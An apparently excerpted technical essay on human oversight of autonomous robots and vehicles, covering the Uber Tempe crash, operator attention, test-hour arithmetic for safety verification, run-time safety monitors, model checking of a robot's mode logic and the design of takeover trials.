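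A clear alarm can regain an inattentive person's attention. About 19 minutes before the crash, the Uber car announced that its software was disengaging, and the same operator took manual control three seconds later. But in Volvo's simulation, the collision warning would have sounded only 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for an operator who again took three seconds. Automatic braking started 1.4 seconds before impact and usually prevented the collision. Alarms therefore suit hazards that develop slowly, and they work only for hazards the software detects. People also learn to ignore alarms that are often false. For home robots, the York guidance recommends dropping or delaying routine interruptions, such as offers of a drink, so that users still respond to urgent ones.

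Designers can also plan for rest. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts for remote staff, who must leave their workstations during breaks. Aurora restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the workspace, and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports fatigue. These precautions are sensible, but the letter gives no figures on whether attention holds up in the twelfth hour. A 12-hour shift may be tolerable for answering requests but far too long for continuous supervision.

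### Who gets the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that the person is often there to take the blame. Designers automate everything they can and leave a human to monitor the system, which people predictably do badly. After an accident, the recordings show someone who was not paying attention, while the decisions that created the job are spread over many meetings and harder to see.

The Tempe crash gives this objection some support. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but its statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. But the NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so the company that designs the job can be expected to plan for it.

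But this case only partly fits the objection that operators are blamed for what they can't avoid. The operator had a clear view and probably enough time to react, and she was breaking a rule she had been taught. The objection is stronger for an operator who obeys every rule and still misses a hazard at the end of a long shift, or whose first warning comes 0.2 seconds before impact.

Defenders of supervision reply that designers can give the person real authority and enough time. Some of Uber's changes did this. It reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. At 25, the car would have taken over nine seconds to cover the 107 metres between it and the pedestrian. Uber also activated the Volvo's automatic braking, so the car still had some protection if the operator's attention lapsed.

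*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies about robots that inspect places such as railways and nuclear sites. Participants wanted proof that operators can intervene when needed, and plans for foreseeable misuse by operators. They also listed reduced situational awareness among the problems to manage.

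To have real authority over the inspection robot, the operator must be able to stop it at any time without justifying the delay to a production manager. The operator also needs enough time to react, which requires a robot speed suited to the actual reactions of someone supervising, only one moving robot per person on shared walkways, and short monitoring shifts. If trained operators still miss a hazard in realistic trials, the designer should make the protective stop responsible for handling it instead, or keep the robot off the walkway.

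## How much verification a person in control can replace

Designers adopt adjustable autonomy partly so that they can test a robot's own decisions less. They can estimate how much less testing is needed once they know how often the operator and the other safeguards fail to stop a dangerous action.

### Why a robot's decisions are expensive to verify

Some machines have driven themselves safely for decades because their owners control the surroundings. On London's Docklands Light Railway, for example, physical barriers restrict access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) contrast such railways with newer robots, which work in complex, changing places they can only partly observe and pursue objectives that nobody has fully defined. A person sent to read a gauge will stand aside for a stretcher without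 being told, but a robot will do so only if a designer thought of the case or the software learned something that happens to cover it.

A complete set of requirements for such a robot is therefore hard to write. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that people expect human decision makers to act reasonably, but that "reasonable" is very difficult to turn into a set of requirements. Engineers also check many requirements against a model of the robot's surroundings, and they cannot model a situation they have not thought of.

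Certification has the same difficulty. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* that current approaches often assume engineers can identify a finite list of hazards in advance, and that the list will not change during the system's life. In the inspection robot's plant, the list changes whenever a contractor brings in an unfamiliar machine. If the robot's software keeps learning after delivery, its behaviour may change too.

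Learned components are hard to verify even if they stop learning. Developers train them on examples instead of writing rules, so the objective is never stated directly. A neural network may also classify two pictures differently even when a person can't tell them apart, and nobody can test it on every picture.

Serious failures are also rare, so finding them takes a long time. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Confirming that rate through real driving would mean running unverified vehicles for a long time.

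### Who claims that a person lightens the task

In *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper on robots for radioactive, toxic and other hazardous places, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) describe a common route to autonomy that starts with remote control and gradually delegates decisions to software. They write that automating only a few tasks or decisions at a time "can aid Verification & Validation and monitoring efforts". The claim is modest, since each delegated decision still needs verification.

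The period of human control can also supply evidence. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest logging how operators do a task safely and later using the logs to check the software. For the tasks that matter most to safety, they suggest a prototype that only advises the operator. The inspection robot's software could record the route it would have chosen while the operator steers, which would give engineers many hours of decisions that put nobody at risk. However, these recordings would not show how the robot deals with the consequences of its own choices, such as ending up in a gap that the operator would have avoided.

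*Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, a 2019 review, argues more broadly that using human expert knowledge makes robots more widely applicable and easier to adopt. That may well be true, but it doesn't necessarily make them easier to prove safe.

The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, bases the amount of checking partly on how much control the software has over hardware. According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, the standard has five categories for that control and four for how severe the harm could be, which together determine the minimum set of safety tasks. Software that only advises the inspection robot's operator could therefore need fewer tasks than software that drives the robot.

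### Three premises

The argument for lighter verification holds only if someone can interrupt every dangerous action before it does harm, the operator notices the danger and acts in time, and the means of interruption is simple enough for engineers to analyse fully.

Many dangerous actions allow time for an interruption. If the inspection robot is heading for a worker ten metres away, the operator has several seconds to stop it. But if its arm opens the wrong valve, the release may begin before anyone can react, and stopping the arm will not close the valve. Sometimes no suitable person is available. McDermid and colleagues' safety process has a separate phase for cases where a system leaves its intended operating conditions and handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical. Designers can claim no saving in verification for an action that nobody can interrupt. They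 have to verify it as if there were no operator, or take the decision away from the software, as the inspection robot's designers did with the valve.

The level of autonomy partly determines whether the operator can be expected to notice a danger. Fisher and colleagues define their levels by what the operator must be ready to do. Under partial autonomy, the operator monitors the system and must be prepared to intervene immediately. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond to a request, and under high autonomy, the operator may leave. A robot can request help only with problems it detects, so the operator can replace some of the verification for recognition errors only under partial autonomy. *Building Strong Semiautonomous Systems* warns that operators may not take over even when the robot asks.

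The means of interrupting a robot can be as simple as a stop button, a heartbeat signal and a set of brakes, which have so few states that engineers can examine them all. But the operator also needs the camera, the video link and the display to know when to press the button. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend keeping remote control as a backup in case the autonomous software fails, and add that the remote-control link then becomes part of the system and needs its own evidence of safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues' list of assurance challenges includes designing interfaces that give operators enough information.

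The operator is harder to analyse than any of this equipment. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use simulations to learn a coarse model of how a person behaves, then calculate whether any controller could guarantee safety with that person. If none can, the designer refines the model or changes what the automation controls. They demonstrate this on a simplified driving scenario. The guarantee applies to the modelled person, and a real operator may do something the model leaves out.

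### How many test hours an operator saves

A dangerous action, for this calculation, is one that would cause harm if nothing stopped it. Suppose a robot performs such actions at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it performs none in T hours is e^(−rT). Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r if they see no dangerous action in a test long enough for that chance to fall to 5 per cent:

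e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

If the target is one harmful event per million hours and there are no safeguards, the test has to run for 3 million hours in total. That would take 1,500 inspection robots one year, with each running 2,000 hours.

Safeguards allow a higher rate of dangerous actions. Let m be the operator's miss probability and s the chance that the protective stop fails when needed. If the two fail independently, the rate of harm h is

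h = r · m · s

and the failure-free test needs about 3 · m · s / h hours. The table applies this formula to the same target, using illustrative values for the safeguards.

| Safeguards | Dangerous actions allowed per million hours | Test hours without a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,000,000 |
| Operator who misses half | 2 | 1,500,000 |
| Operator who misses 1 in 10 | 10 | 300,000 |
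| Protective stop that fails 1 time in 100 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Operator who misses 1 in 10, and the protective stop | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Three robots could complete the last test in six months. An inattentive operator reduces the test hours by only half, while the protective stop reduces them by 99 per cent without an operator.

Testers have to count every dangerous action, including those that a safeguard stops. If they count only injuries, they are testing the whole system against the original target, which again takes 3 million hours. An operator who steps in early prevents anyone from finding out whether the robot would have corrected itself, so a cautious tester counts those cases as dangerous. A single dangerous action raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so a robot with the better operator and no protective stop would need roughly 474,000 hours in total instead of 300,000.

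The formula also assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same. After a software update, the designers must repeat the test or show why the change cannot affect the result. Hours in a fenced tank yard are weak evidence of how a robot will perform on a crowded walkway. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar limit on certifying a system from logs of its operation, since runs that nobody has observed may fail the requirements even if every logged run meets them. According to the military standard, as LDRA quotes it, engineers cannot estimate software reliability in the same way as hardware reliability. The hours in the table are therefore better for comparing designs than for certifying one.

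Simulation can supply some of the evidence more cheaply. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a field test that exposed 33 bugs in a robot. Researchers could reproduce all but one of them in a crude simulation. But reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one in a situation that the simulation leaves out.

### Evidence about the operator

The miss probability in the formula is a claim about people, and it needs evidence too. If an operator misses each hazard with probability m, the chance of catching n staged hazards in a row is (1 − m)^n. The designers can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss probability is below m when

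(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that the operator's miss rate m is at most 0.1 takes 29 staged takeovers without a miss, and showing that it is at most 0.01 takes 299. If the operator misses one, the 0.1 limit takes 46 takeovers. These figures assume that the trials are independent, and 29 trials with one keen volunteer are mainly evidence about that volunteer rather than about operators in general.

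The result applies only to the conditions in the trials. Twenty-nine successes in daylight with rested operators do not support a miss probability of 0.1 at the end of a night shift. To claim the same figure for day and night, on clear and cluttered walkways, the designers need 29 successes in each of the four combinations.

Being confident about the robot and the operator together takes more evidence. A 300,000-hour test gives 95 per cent confidence in the robot's figure, and 29 takeovers give the same confidence in the operator's. Raising each to 97.5 per cent, which is enough for 95 per cent confidence in both together, takes about 369,000 hours and 36 takeovers.

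A more serious problem is how often the hazards occur. With an operator who misses one hazard in ten and no protective stop, the target allows one dangerous action per 100,000 hours. If staged hazards were that rare, 29 of them would take 2.9 million hours of watching, which is almost the whole test the designers hoped to avoid. The total is about 3/h hours for any miss probability m, where h is the target rate per hour, because the number of trials is about 3/m and the average time between hazards is m/h.

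Designers therefore have to stage hazards far more often than they would really occur, and an operator who meets one every hour is likely to be more alert than one who meets one in a career. Hiding the staged hazards in ordinary shifts reduces this bias. With ten operators and one hidden hazard each per week, 29 trials take about three weeks. One hazard a week is still unrealistically frequent, so the measured miss probability is probably too low.

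The operator's performance also depends on the robot's. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that supervisors find it harder to assure safety as the automation improves, because a supervisor's ability varies with how often the automation fails. A credible safety case must therefore show that the supervisor is alert and can manage failures, and that the automation fails in a way that suits human supervision. When the inspection robot's software improves, its designers have to measure the miss probability again.

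### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying m by s is valid only if the operator and the protective stop fail independently, but the same conditions can make both fail. Suppose workers hose down part of the plant. Spray on the lens obscures the operator's view, and the wet floor makes the robot slide when the protective stop applies the brakes.

Suppose also that one dangerous action in ten happens after hosing. The operator then misses 55 per cent of them, but only 5 per cent at other times, which averages 10 per cent. The protective stop fails in 10 per cent of the cases after hosing and never at other times, for an average of 1 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives one failure of both safeguards in 1,000 dangerous actions. The actual share is

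0.1 × 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.0055

or 5.5 in 1,000. The robot would therefore need 16,500 test hours, not 3,000. In the worst case, the operator misses every hazard that gets past the protective stop. The operator then adds nothing, and the test takes 30,000 hours, the same as with the protective stop alone.

The inspection robot has other shared weaknesses. The operator's stop and the protective stop use the same brakes, so neither works if the brakes fail. Fog could keep both the software and the operator watching the video from detecting a worker. Separate brake circuits and a fixed camera at floor level would help, but the designers should look for common causes before they multiply failure probabilities.

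A gap in coverage has a similar effect. The protective stop does not cover a load hanging from a crane. If only 1 per cent of the robot's dangerous actions are of this kind, the average chance that both safeguards fail is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

which doubles the required test to about 6,000 hours. Half of the remaining harm would come from that 1 per cent. Keeping the robot away from cranes might be cheaper than the extra testing.

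### The limit that process plants set

Engineers at chemical plants have long had to decide how much to rely on an operator. They commonly use layer of protection analysis, in which they estimate how often a dangerous upset begins and multiply that frequency by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. They usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm fails at least one time in ten, so they credit the operator with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

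Even this credit applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the upset, and the operator has a clear instruction, training, and enough time to diagnose the problem and respond, usually a matter of minutes. Engineers can claim a hundredfold reduction or more for an automatic shutdown if they design, test and maintain it to the corresponding grade.

Plants allow a tenfold reduction for an operator who has a clear alarm and minutes to respond. The inspection robot's operator has a harder job, because a misclassified worker sets off no alarm and the operator has only seconds to respond. A miss probability of 0.1 is therefore a generous assumption for supervised driving. Even if 299 staged takeovers seemed to support 0.01, a cautious assessor would still ask why this operator should get ten times the credit of the plant operator.

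### Automatic backup

A designer can also have a second piece of software check the robot while it runs and intervene when the robot breaks a safety rule, an approach called run-time assurance. The protective stop is a basic form, and more elaborate versions monitor the robot's speed, force, position or planned action. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the monitor should be simpler and easier to analyse than the component it checks, and it may need separate hardware so that one fault cannot disable both. They also recommend that a "governor" of this kind check the output of a machine-learning classifier before it can affect the robot's movements.

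*Safe-ROS* (2025) applies the idea to an inspection robot for the British nuclear sector. One subsystem does the routine work, and a separate safety system oversees it through what process engineers call safety instrumented functions. The researchers expressed one safety requirement as a formal property, verified that a safety function met it, and integrated the function into the robot. Their results show that the approach works for that requirement, and each further requirement would need the same steps.

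Other researchers have used monitors around people and in ordinary workplaces. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a case study from an industrial robotics competition in which a monitor checked the distance between an overhead gantry robot and a human operator against limits derived from standards for collaborative robots. The French laboratory LAAS has developed a method for working out monitors' safety rules. Its paper *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a livestock-feeding robot among the method's applications.

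A monitor reacts faster than a person and is not affected by boredom. It also takes much less time to test. A machine can trigger the inspection robot's protective stop 299 times in a day or two, whereas 299 realistic takeovers would occupy a team of operators for months. But a monitor enforces only the rules it was given, using only what its sensors detect. A person may notice that a worker is about to step off a ladder, or that the robot is heading for a spill that none of its sensors can identify.

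A monitor also needs a safe response. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that no longer slows down as quickly as it should. A monitor can detect this, but detection doesn't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, so designers have to choose and verify the response in advance. They must also leave the robot enough freedom to work, and LAAS reports that this requirement is often why its method finds no acceptable set of rules. A monitor that stopped the inspection robot whenever anything came within five metres would be easy to verify, but it would prevent the robot from ever getting down a walkway.

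Formal checks can reduce how much testing some decisions need, even without a backup of either kind. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, verify that the decision-making part of a system never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. This is feasible because high-level decisions involve a limited number of distinct choices, even though the movements that follow can vary endlessly. The guarantee doesn't cover the effects of those choices, so a robot that mistakes a worker for a pipe fitting can pass the check and still hit the worker. The robot therefore needs a backup for perception errors.

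### Whether the burden shrinks or moves

Supporters of human control can point out that even if the operator misses one hazard in ten, the test of the robot's decisions is 90 per cent shorter, and that a few dozen takeovers in each condition take far less time than 2.7 million hours of driving. Delegating a few decisions at a time also gives engineers a smaller problem to analyse at each step. But Luckcuck and colleagues do not extend this reasoning to people near the robot. Under their principles, operators and users should come close to a robot only after its developers have demonstrated that it cannot harm them under any circumstance, including failures. On a strict reading, supervision from a control room could not justify letting a 100-kilogram robot share a walkway with workers.

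Critics reply that a person in control gives engineers new things to verify. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, warn that coordination between a system and its operator may introduce additional failures with safety-critical consequences. Transfers of control are the obvious example. If k is the number of transfers per hour and q the chance that a transfer causes harm, the total becomes

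h = r · m · s + k · q

With one transfer of control an hour, if one transfer in a million caused harm, transfers alone would use up the whole allowance of one harmful event per million hours. Showing by testing alone that the rate is lower would take 3 million transfers without harm, however good the robot's own decisions were.

As critics point out, keeping a person in control moves verification work elsewhere, but much of it moves to parts that are easier to check. The inspection robot's mode logic is small enough for engineers to analyse every transition instead of relying on millions of trials. They can also test the stop button, the radio link and the brakes thoroughly. Because the operator's attention can't be tested that thoroughly, the safety case should claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from it, and only for hazards that develop slowly enough for someone to see and stop.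 Any larger reduction has to come from the protective stop, a lower speed or stronger evidence about the software.

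## Checking the requirements, the design and the takeover

The inspection robot's designers plan to claim that the operator reduces risk tenfold, that the protective stop reduces it by a larger factor, and that the mode logic has no errors. Each claim needs a different kind of check. The order of work also matters, because a mistake in an early step can spoil later ones. If the designers discover after six months of operator trials that a requirement is wrong, they may have to repeat the trials.

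| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Write the safety requirements | Every known hazard has a checkable requirement | That the team knows every hazard |
| Check them for gaps and conflicts | Each combination of mode and event has exactly one required response | That the response is the right one |
| Analyse the design | A model of the design meets the requirements in every state it can reach | That the real robot behaves like the model |
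| Test the equipment | How the buttons, radio and brakes perform under the test conditions | Whether anyone will press the button |
| Test with people | How often and how quickly people like the participants stop the robot | How they will behave after years without a failure |
| Assemble the safety case | Which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on | That an assumption without evidence is true |

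Designers usually repeat these steps. For example, if operators in a trial try to stop the robot by letting go of the joystick, the team needs a new requirement and another round of analysis.

### Writing requirements that someone can check

A tester can't check the requirement "The robot shall hand over control safely" because it doesn't state when, how quickly or what counts as safe. A checkable requirement states the condition, the part of the system responsible, the response and the time allowed. *Safe-ROS* describes the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which has a field for each of these. If the writer leaves the time field blank, it defaults to "eventually", so a robot could meet a requirement to stop however long it took.

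Three of the inspection robot's requirements, in plain words, are:

- Approval: the level of autonomy never rises unless the operator approves that rise.
- Stop: after the operator presses stop, the robot halts and does not drive again until the operator selects a mode and confirms it.
- Heartbeat: the robot is standing still no later than 1.5 seconds after the last heartbeat signal from the desk.

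The 1.5 seconds consist of half a second of waiting and one second of braking from top speed. All the figures for this robot are illustrative.

Engineers can write the approval requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G (rise → approve)

G means "at every step", and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". "Rise" is true at any step where the level is higher than at the step before. Supervised counts as level 2, Direct as level 1, and both Stopped and Lost connection as level 0. "Approve" is true at a step where the operator selects the new level and confirms it.

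The definition of "approve" affects what the formula permits. If the team had made "approve" true whenever the operator had approved the level at some time during the shift, the formula would look the same, but one confirmation in the morning would permit every later rise.

To look for gaps, the designers can draw a grid with the four modes down the side and the events, such as a press of the stop button or a radio failure, along the top. With eight events, the grid has 32 cells, and the designers write the required response in each. An empty cell is a gap, and a cell with two different responses is a conflict. The team might find a gap because nobody decided what happens when a worker presses the button on the robot's body while the connection is down.

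Other conflicts depend on where the robot is. If the radio fails while the robot is in a narrow escape route, the heartbeat requirement makes it stop there, but another requirement might forbid it to block the way. Better software would not resolve this conflict, so the robot needs someone beside it in such passages.

A robot that never moves would meet the approval, stop and heartbeat requirements, so there must also be a requirement that the robot can do its job. For example, the operator should always be able to get from Stopped to Supervised while the equipment is working and the path is clear. Gleirscher and Calinescu's *Verification of deciding requirements*, University of York guidance on safety controllers for robots that work beside people, includes similar checks. The controller should make unnecessary interruptions as unlikely as possible, and the task should finish when everyone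 behaves normally.

### Searching every state of the mode logic

Model checking is an automatic search through everything a model of the design can do. Engineers describe the mode logic as a set of states and the events that lead between them. The model checker starts from the initial state, applies every possible event, records each new state and repeats this from there until no new states appear. If it reaches a state or a change of state that breaks a requirement, it prints a counterexample, the sequence of events that led there.

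It is the most common formal method in robotics research. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) found it in 130 of the 181 papers they surveyed for *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*.

The first draft of the inspection robot's mode logic has four modes and a saved "last mode" with three possible values. The model also records four yes-or-no conditions: whether the connection works, whether the scanner field is clear, whether the joystick is centred, and whether the operator has pressed stop since last approving a mode. That makes at most 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 states, which a computer can search immediately.

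In this draft, a restored connection brings back the last mode. The search produces this counterexample to the stop requirement:

| Step | Event | Mode in the first draft | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator selects Supervised and confirms | Supervised | Drives along the walkway |
| 2 | The radio fails | Lost connection, with "Supervised" saved | Brakes and waits |
| 3 | The operator presses stop at the desk, but the command never arrives | Lost connection | Stands still |
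| 4 | The radio recovers | Supervised | Drives off |

The operator pressed stop and has good reason to expect the robot to stay where it is. Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault, because it occurs only when the operator presses stop and the radio disconnects in a particular order. A tester who presses stop while the radio works sees the robot stop, and one who only disconnects the radio sees it brake.

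Step 4 also breaks the approval requirement, because the level rises from 0 to 2 without the operator approving it. With the looser definition of "approve", the confirmation in step 1 would have counted as approval, and the search would have found no violation of that requirement.

Making the desk repeat the stop command until the robot acknowledges it would not fix the fault. Another search would show that the robot could still restore Supervised just before the repeated command arrives, and start moving. In the final mode logic, the robot can only enter Stopped when the connection is restored. The saved mode then has no purpose, so the designers can delete it, which cuts the model to 64 states.

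The search covers only events included in the model. Suppose the operator confirms Supervised just as the radio fails, and the message arrives ten seconds later, after the connection returns. If the model has no delayed messages, the search will miss the possibility that the robot might act on this old approval. The designers have to add delayed messages to the model and make the robot reject any confirmation sent before the interruption.

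*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) applies this kind of modelling to a nuclear inspection robot. When the radiation dose passes a critical threshold, the robot halts in an emergency mode that it cannot leave by itself and waits for someone to recover it. A model checker can confirm that no sequence of events leads out of that mode. The hazard analysis must address whether the robot should halt where the radiation is strong, since somebody may then have to fetch it.

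Models have to stay small. If the inspection robot's model also recorded its position to the nearest centimetre in a plant 100 metres square, the 192 states would become about 19 billion. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion. They usually leave out details such as position, so they can use a model of the mode logic to show that the robot enters Stopped, but not that it stops before it reaches the worker.

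The result also depends on assumptions about everything outside the model. Gleirscher and Calinescu name three for their safety controllers: the sensors supply dependable information, the machinery carries out commands accurately, and the operator's behaviour stays within reasonable limits and is never "outrageous or miraculous". All three assumptions have to be tested.

### A separately verified stop

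*Safe-ROS* shows how much a proof can establish about a nuclear inspection robot with a separate safety system. The robot's programs run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software that passes messages between them. The researchers used an earlier hazard analysis to choose the requirement that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles. They made it checkable by specifying that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres.

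The safety program contains a single rule: when it receives information that something is too close, it sends a stop request and records that the robot has stopped. A second program normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the motors, but after a stop request it replaces them with zero.

The researchers checked the two programs separately. For the safety program they used a model checker and the formula

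G (too_close → F stopped)

where F means "at some later time". The checker could not handle time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually". The formula also concerns what the safety program has recorded. Because the program itself records "stopped" after sending its request, the formula would hold even if the brakes had failed.

For the second program, the researchers wrote a simplified version in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and proved that a stop request always sets the outgoing speed to zero. The robot runs a separate Python version, so someone has to check that the two match. In the Dafny version, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, but the robot, as described in the paper, resumes normal driving once no new stop requests arrive.

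The trials took place in a simulated nuclear waste store and a university laboratory. The robot, a small four-wheeled vehicle, had to visit three inspection points and return. In the simulation, the safety system intervened so often that the researchers adjusted the route-planning software, but the safety system still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold, though the paper does not give the number of trials.

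These results are good evidence that the stop request gets through and overrides the navigation software. They are not evidence that five centimetres is enough. With the inspection robot's brakes and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a stop that begins five centimetres from an obstacle prevents a collision only at speeds up to

v = −0.2 + √(0.2² + 2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

The two systems also shared a laser scanner, a computer and some ROS software, so one fault could have disabled both. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept and intend to separate the systems fully in a final version.

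### Testing the equipment

Equipment tests supply the figures that the analysis took for granted. For the inspection robot, the most important are the delay before the brakes act and the braking rate. The team should measure both with a low battery and worn tyres, on the wettest floor where the robot will drive. Suppose the braking rate there is 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 1. The robot then stands still 2.5 seconds after the last heartbeat, a second later than the requirement allows. Halving its top speed to 0.5 metres per second brings the time back to

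0.5 + 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.5 seconds

Testers also have to cause faults on purpose, for example by unplugging the antenna, freezing the video while the heartbeat continues, crashing the main computer or covering the scanner. They should also reproduce every counterexample from the model checker, so in one test they should press stop while the radio is down and then restore the connection.

Simulation can cover many more combinations, but it may make the hardware look better than it is. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements. The researchers injected faults, and monitoring programs detected them. The physical tests also exposed hardware limits relevant to requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. The same report describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where it may lose its signal. Its developers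 focused on making it retrace its path and land safely, and tested this in a laboratory and in a simulator that models mines and the people in them.

### Comparing a model, a simulation and people

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking, simulation and user experiments to the same task. BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The difficulty of handing over an object resembles that of handing over control, since the robot must not let go before the person is ready.

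The researchers set a target of 95 per cent successful handovers for a factory and 60 per cent for a research laboratory. Their probabilistic model checker calculated a success rate of almost 100 per cent. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the robot kept dropping the leg, a failure the model did not include. In 100 attempts without a person, the real robot dropped the leg three times.

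Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to register a gentle pull seven times, and lost track of the hand's position three times.

The researchers put these failure rates into the simulation, which then gave 87.8 per cent over 500 runs. The model still gave almost 100 per cent because it let the sensors retry until they succeeded, whereas the measured rates applied to a whole handover. After the researchers corrected this and added the other failures, the model gave 88.0 per cent.

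That close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's final figure is simply the product of the separate success rates:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three factors, for the pull, hand position and grip, come from the same 100 handovers that gave the 88 per cent figure. The disagreements were more useful than the agreement because each one led the researchers to a fault in the robot or an error in a model.

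| Method | What it revealed | What it did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | The release logic met its requirements, apart from the failures built into the model | Speeds and distances, which the model left out |
| Simulation | Dropped legs; a crash of the control program, once in 500 runs; excessive speed at the start in 63 of 500 runs | Fast movement within 10 centimetres of a person, because the two never came that close |
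| User experiments | Missed pulls and hand positions; excessive speed at the start in 20 of 98 tests | People who were not ready, because every participant was |

The 20 speed violations come from the study's table of results. Its text gives 78, which is the number of tests that passed.

The simulation also missed a fault because of how the researchers had translated a requirement. The robot had to hand over the leg whenever the person was ready, and the automatic check counted the person as ready when the sensors reported it. The check found no violations in 446 simulated tests. In the experiments, where observers judged readiness by watching, the robot failed to hand the leg to a ready person in 10 of 98 tests.

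The most dangerous error would be for the robot to let go of the leg when the person is not ready. The experiments gave no rate for this error, because every participant looked, pulled and held the leg as instructed. The researchers then set the rate to zero in the model, so the model checker gave a probability of 1 that the robot never releases the leg to an unready person. That figure partly reflects the missing data. The researchers also tested the release logic in 53 such cases in simulation and found no violation.

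### Testing takeovers with people

A takeover trial should resemble the job closely enough for its result to apply there. For the inspection robot, the team could place a soft dummy, posed like a crouching worker, beside a pump and make the software ignore it. The robot then drives towards the dummy while an operator supervises. The protective stop stays on, and if it triggers before the operator intervenes, the trial counts as a miss.

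The operator should not be able to predict the failure. A computer can choose the times at random, and anyone sitting with the operator should not know them either, because they could reveal a time by glancing at the clock. Some watches should contain no failure and others should contain two, or operators will learn to relax after the first. Participants still have to agree beforehand that staged failures may happen during the study. Webster and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee before their experiments.

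Each test watch should last as long as a real one. If operators will supervise for an hour at a time, a ten-minute session measures their attention when it is probably at its best. Operators should also deal with their usual telephone calls, alarms and paperwork during the test.

The participants should be the people who will do the job, including those on the night shift and those who dislike the robot. Tests of a household robot need people who have never met its designers. In the handover study, eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, and each volunteer received clear instructions and practised until three handovers in a row succeeded. That was adequate for demonstrating the method, which was the researchers' aim. They found no significant effect of experience, but with only two newcomers they could have detected only a large one.

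The team has to measure how the operator detects the danger and how well they recover from it. For detection, it records the time from when the dummy appears on the video until the operator acts, and how far from the dummy the robot stops. The team should count every response longer than the five seconds used in the stopping calculation as a miss, because the average alone can be misleading. Operators could average three seconds even if one in five took seven.

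Recovery begins once the robot has stopped. The team notes whether the operator understands why it stopped, looks at the surroundings before restarting it and chooses a suitable mode. The team also counts needless stops, because an operator who stops the robot every minute will miss very little in a trial, but nobody will keep that up for a year.

The team should decide before the first trial when it will stop testing and which trials it may exclude. In the series of 29 takeovers that supports a miss probability below 0.1, an operator who really misses one hazard in ten has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the team discards each failed series and starts again, up to ten series in all, the chance of passing rises to

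1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

or 38 per cent. Excluding a miss because the operator was tired has a similar effect, since real operators get tired too. The plan also needs a safety rule, for example that the trials end at once if the robot touches anyone.

### Monitoring during operation

Some faults will appear only after the robot has started work. Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, describe a workflow that continues while the robot is operating. Their example is a farm robot that treats strawberry plants with short-wave ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. In their risk analysis, they identified a critical case in which the robot fails to detect someone entering the danger zone while it moves between rows.

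The robot's safety controller responds according to how close a person is and whether the person is trained. If a trained worker is at middle distance, the robot sounds an alarm and slows down. If an untrained person is at the same distance, or anyone is close by, the robot switches off the light and stops. The researchers modelled the controller as a set of states and used a model checker to verify that each response comes within a fixed time.

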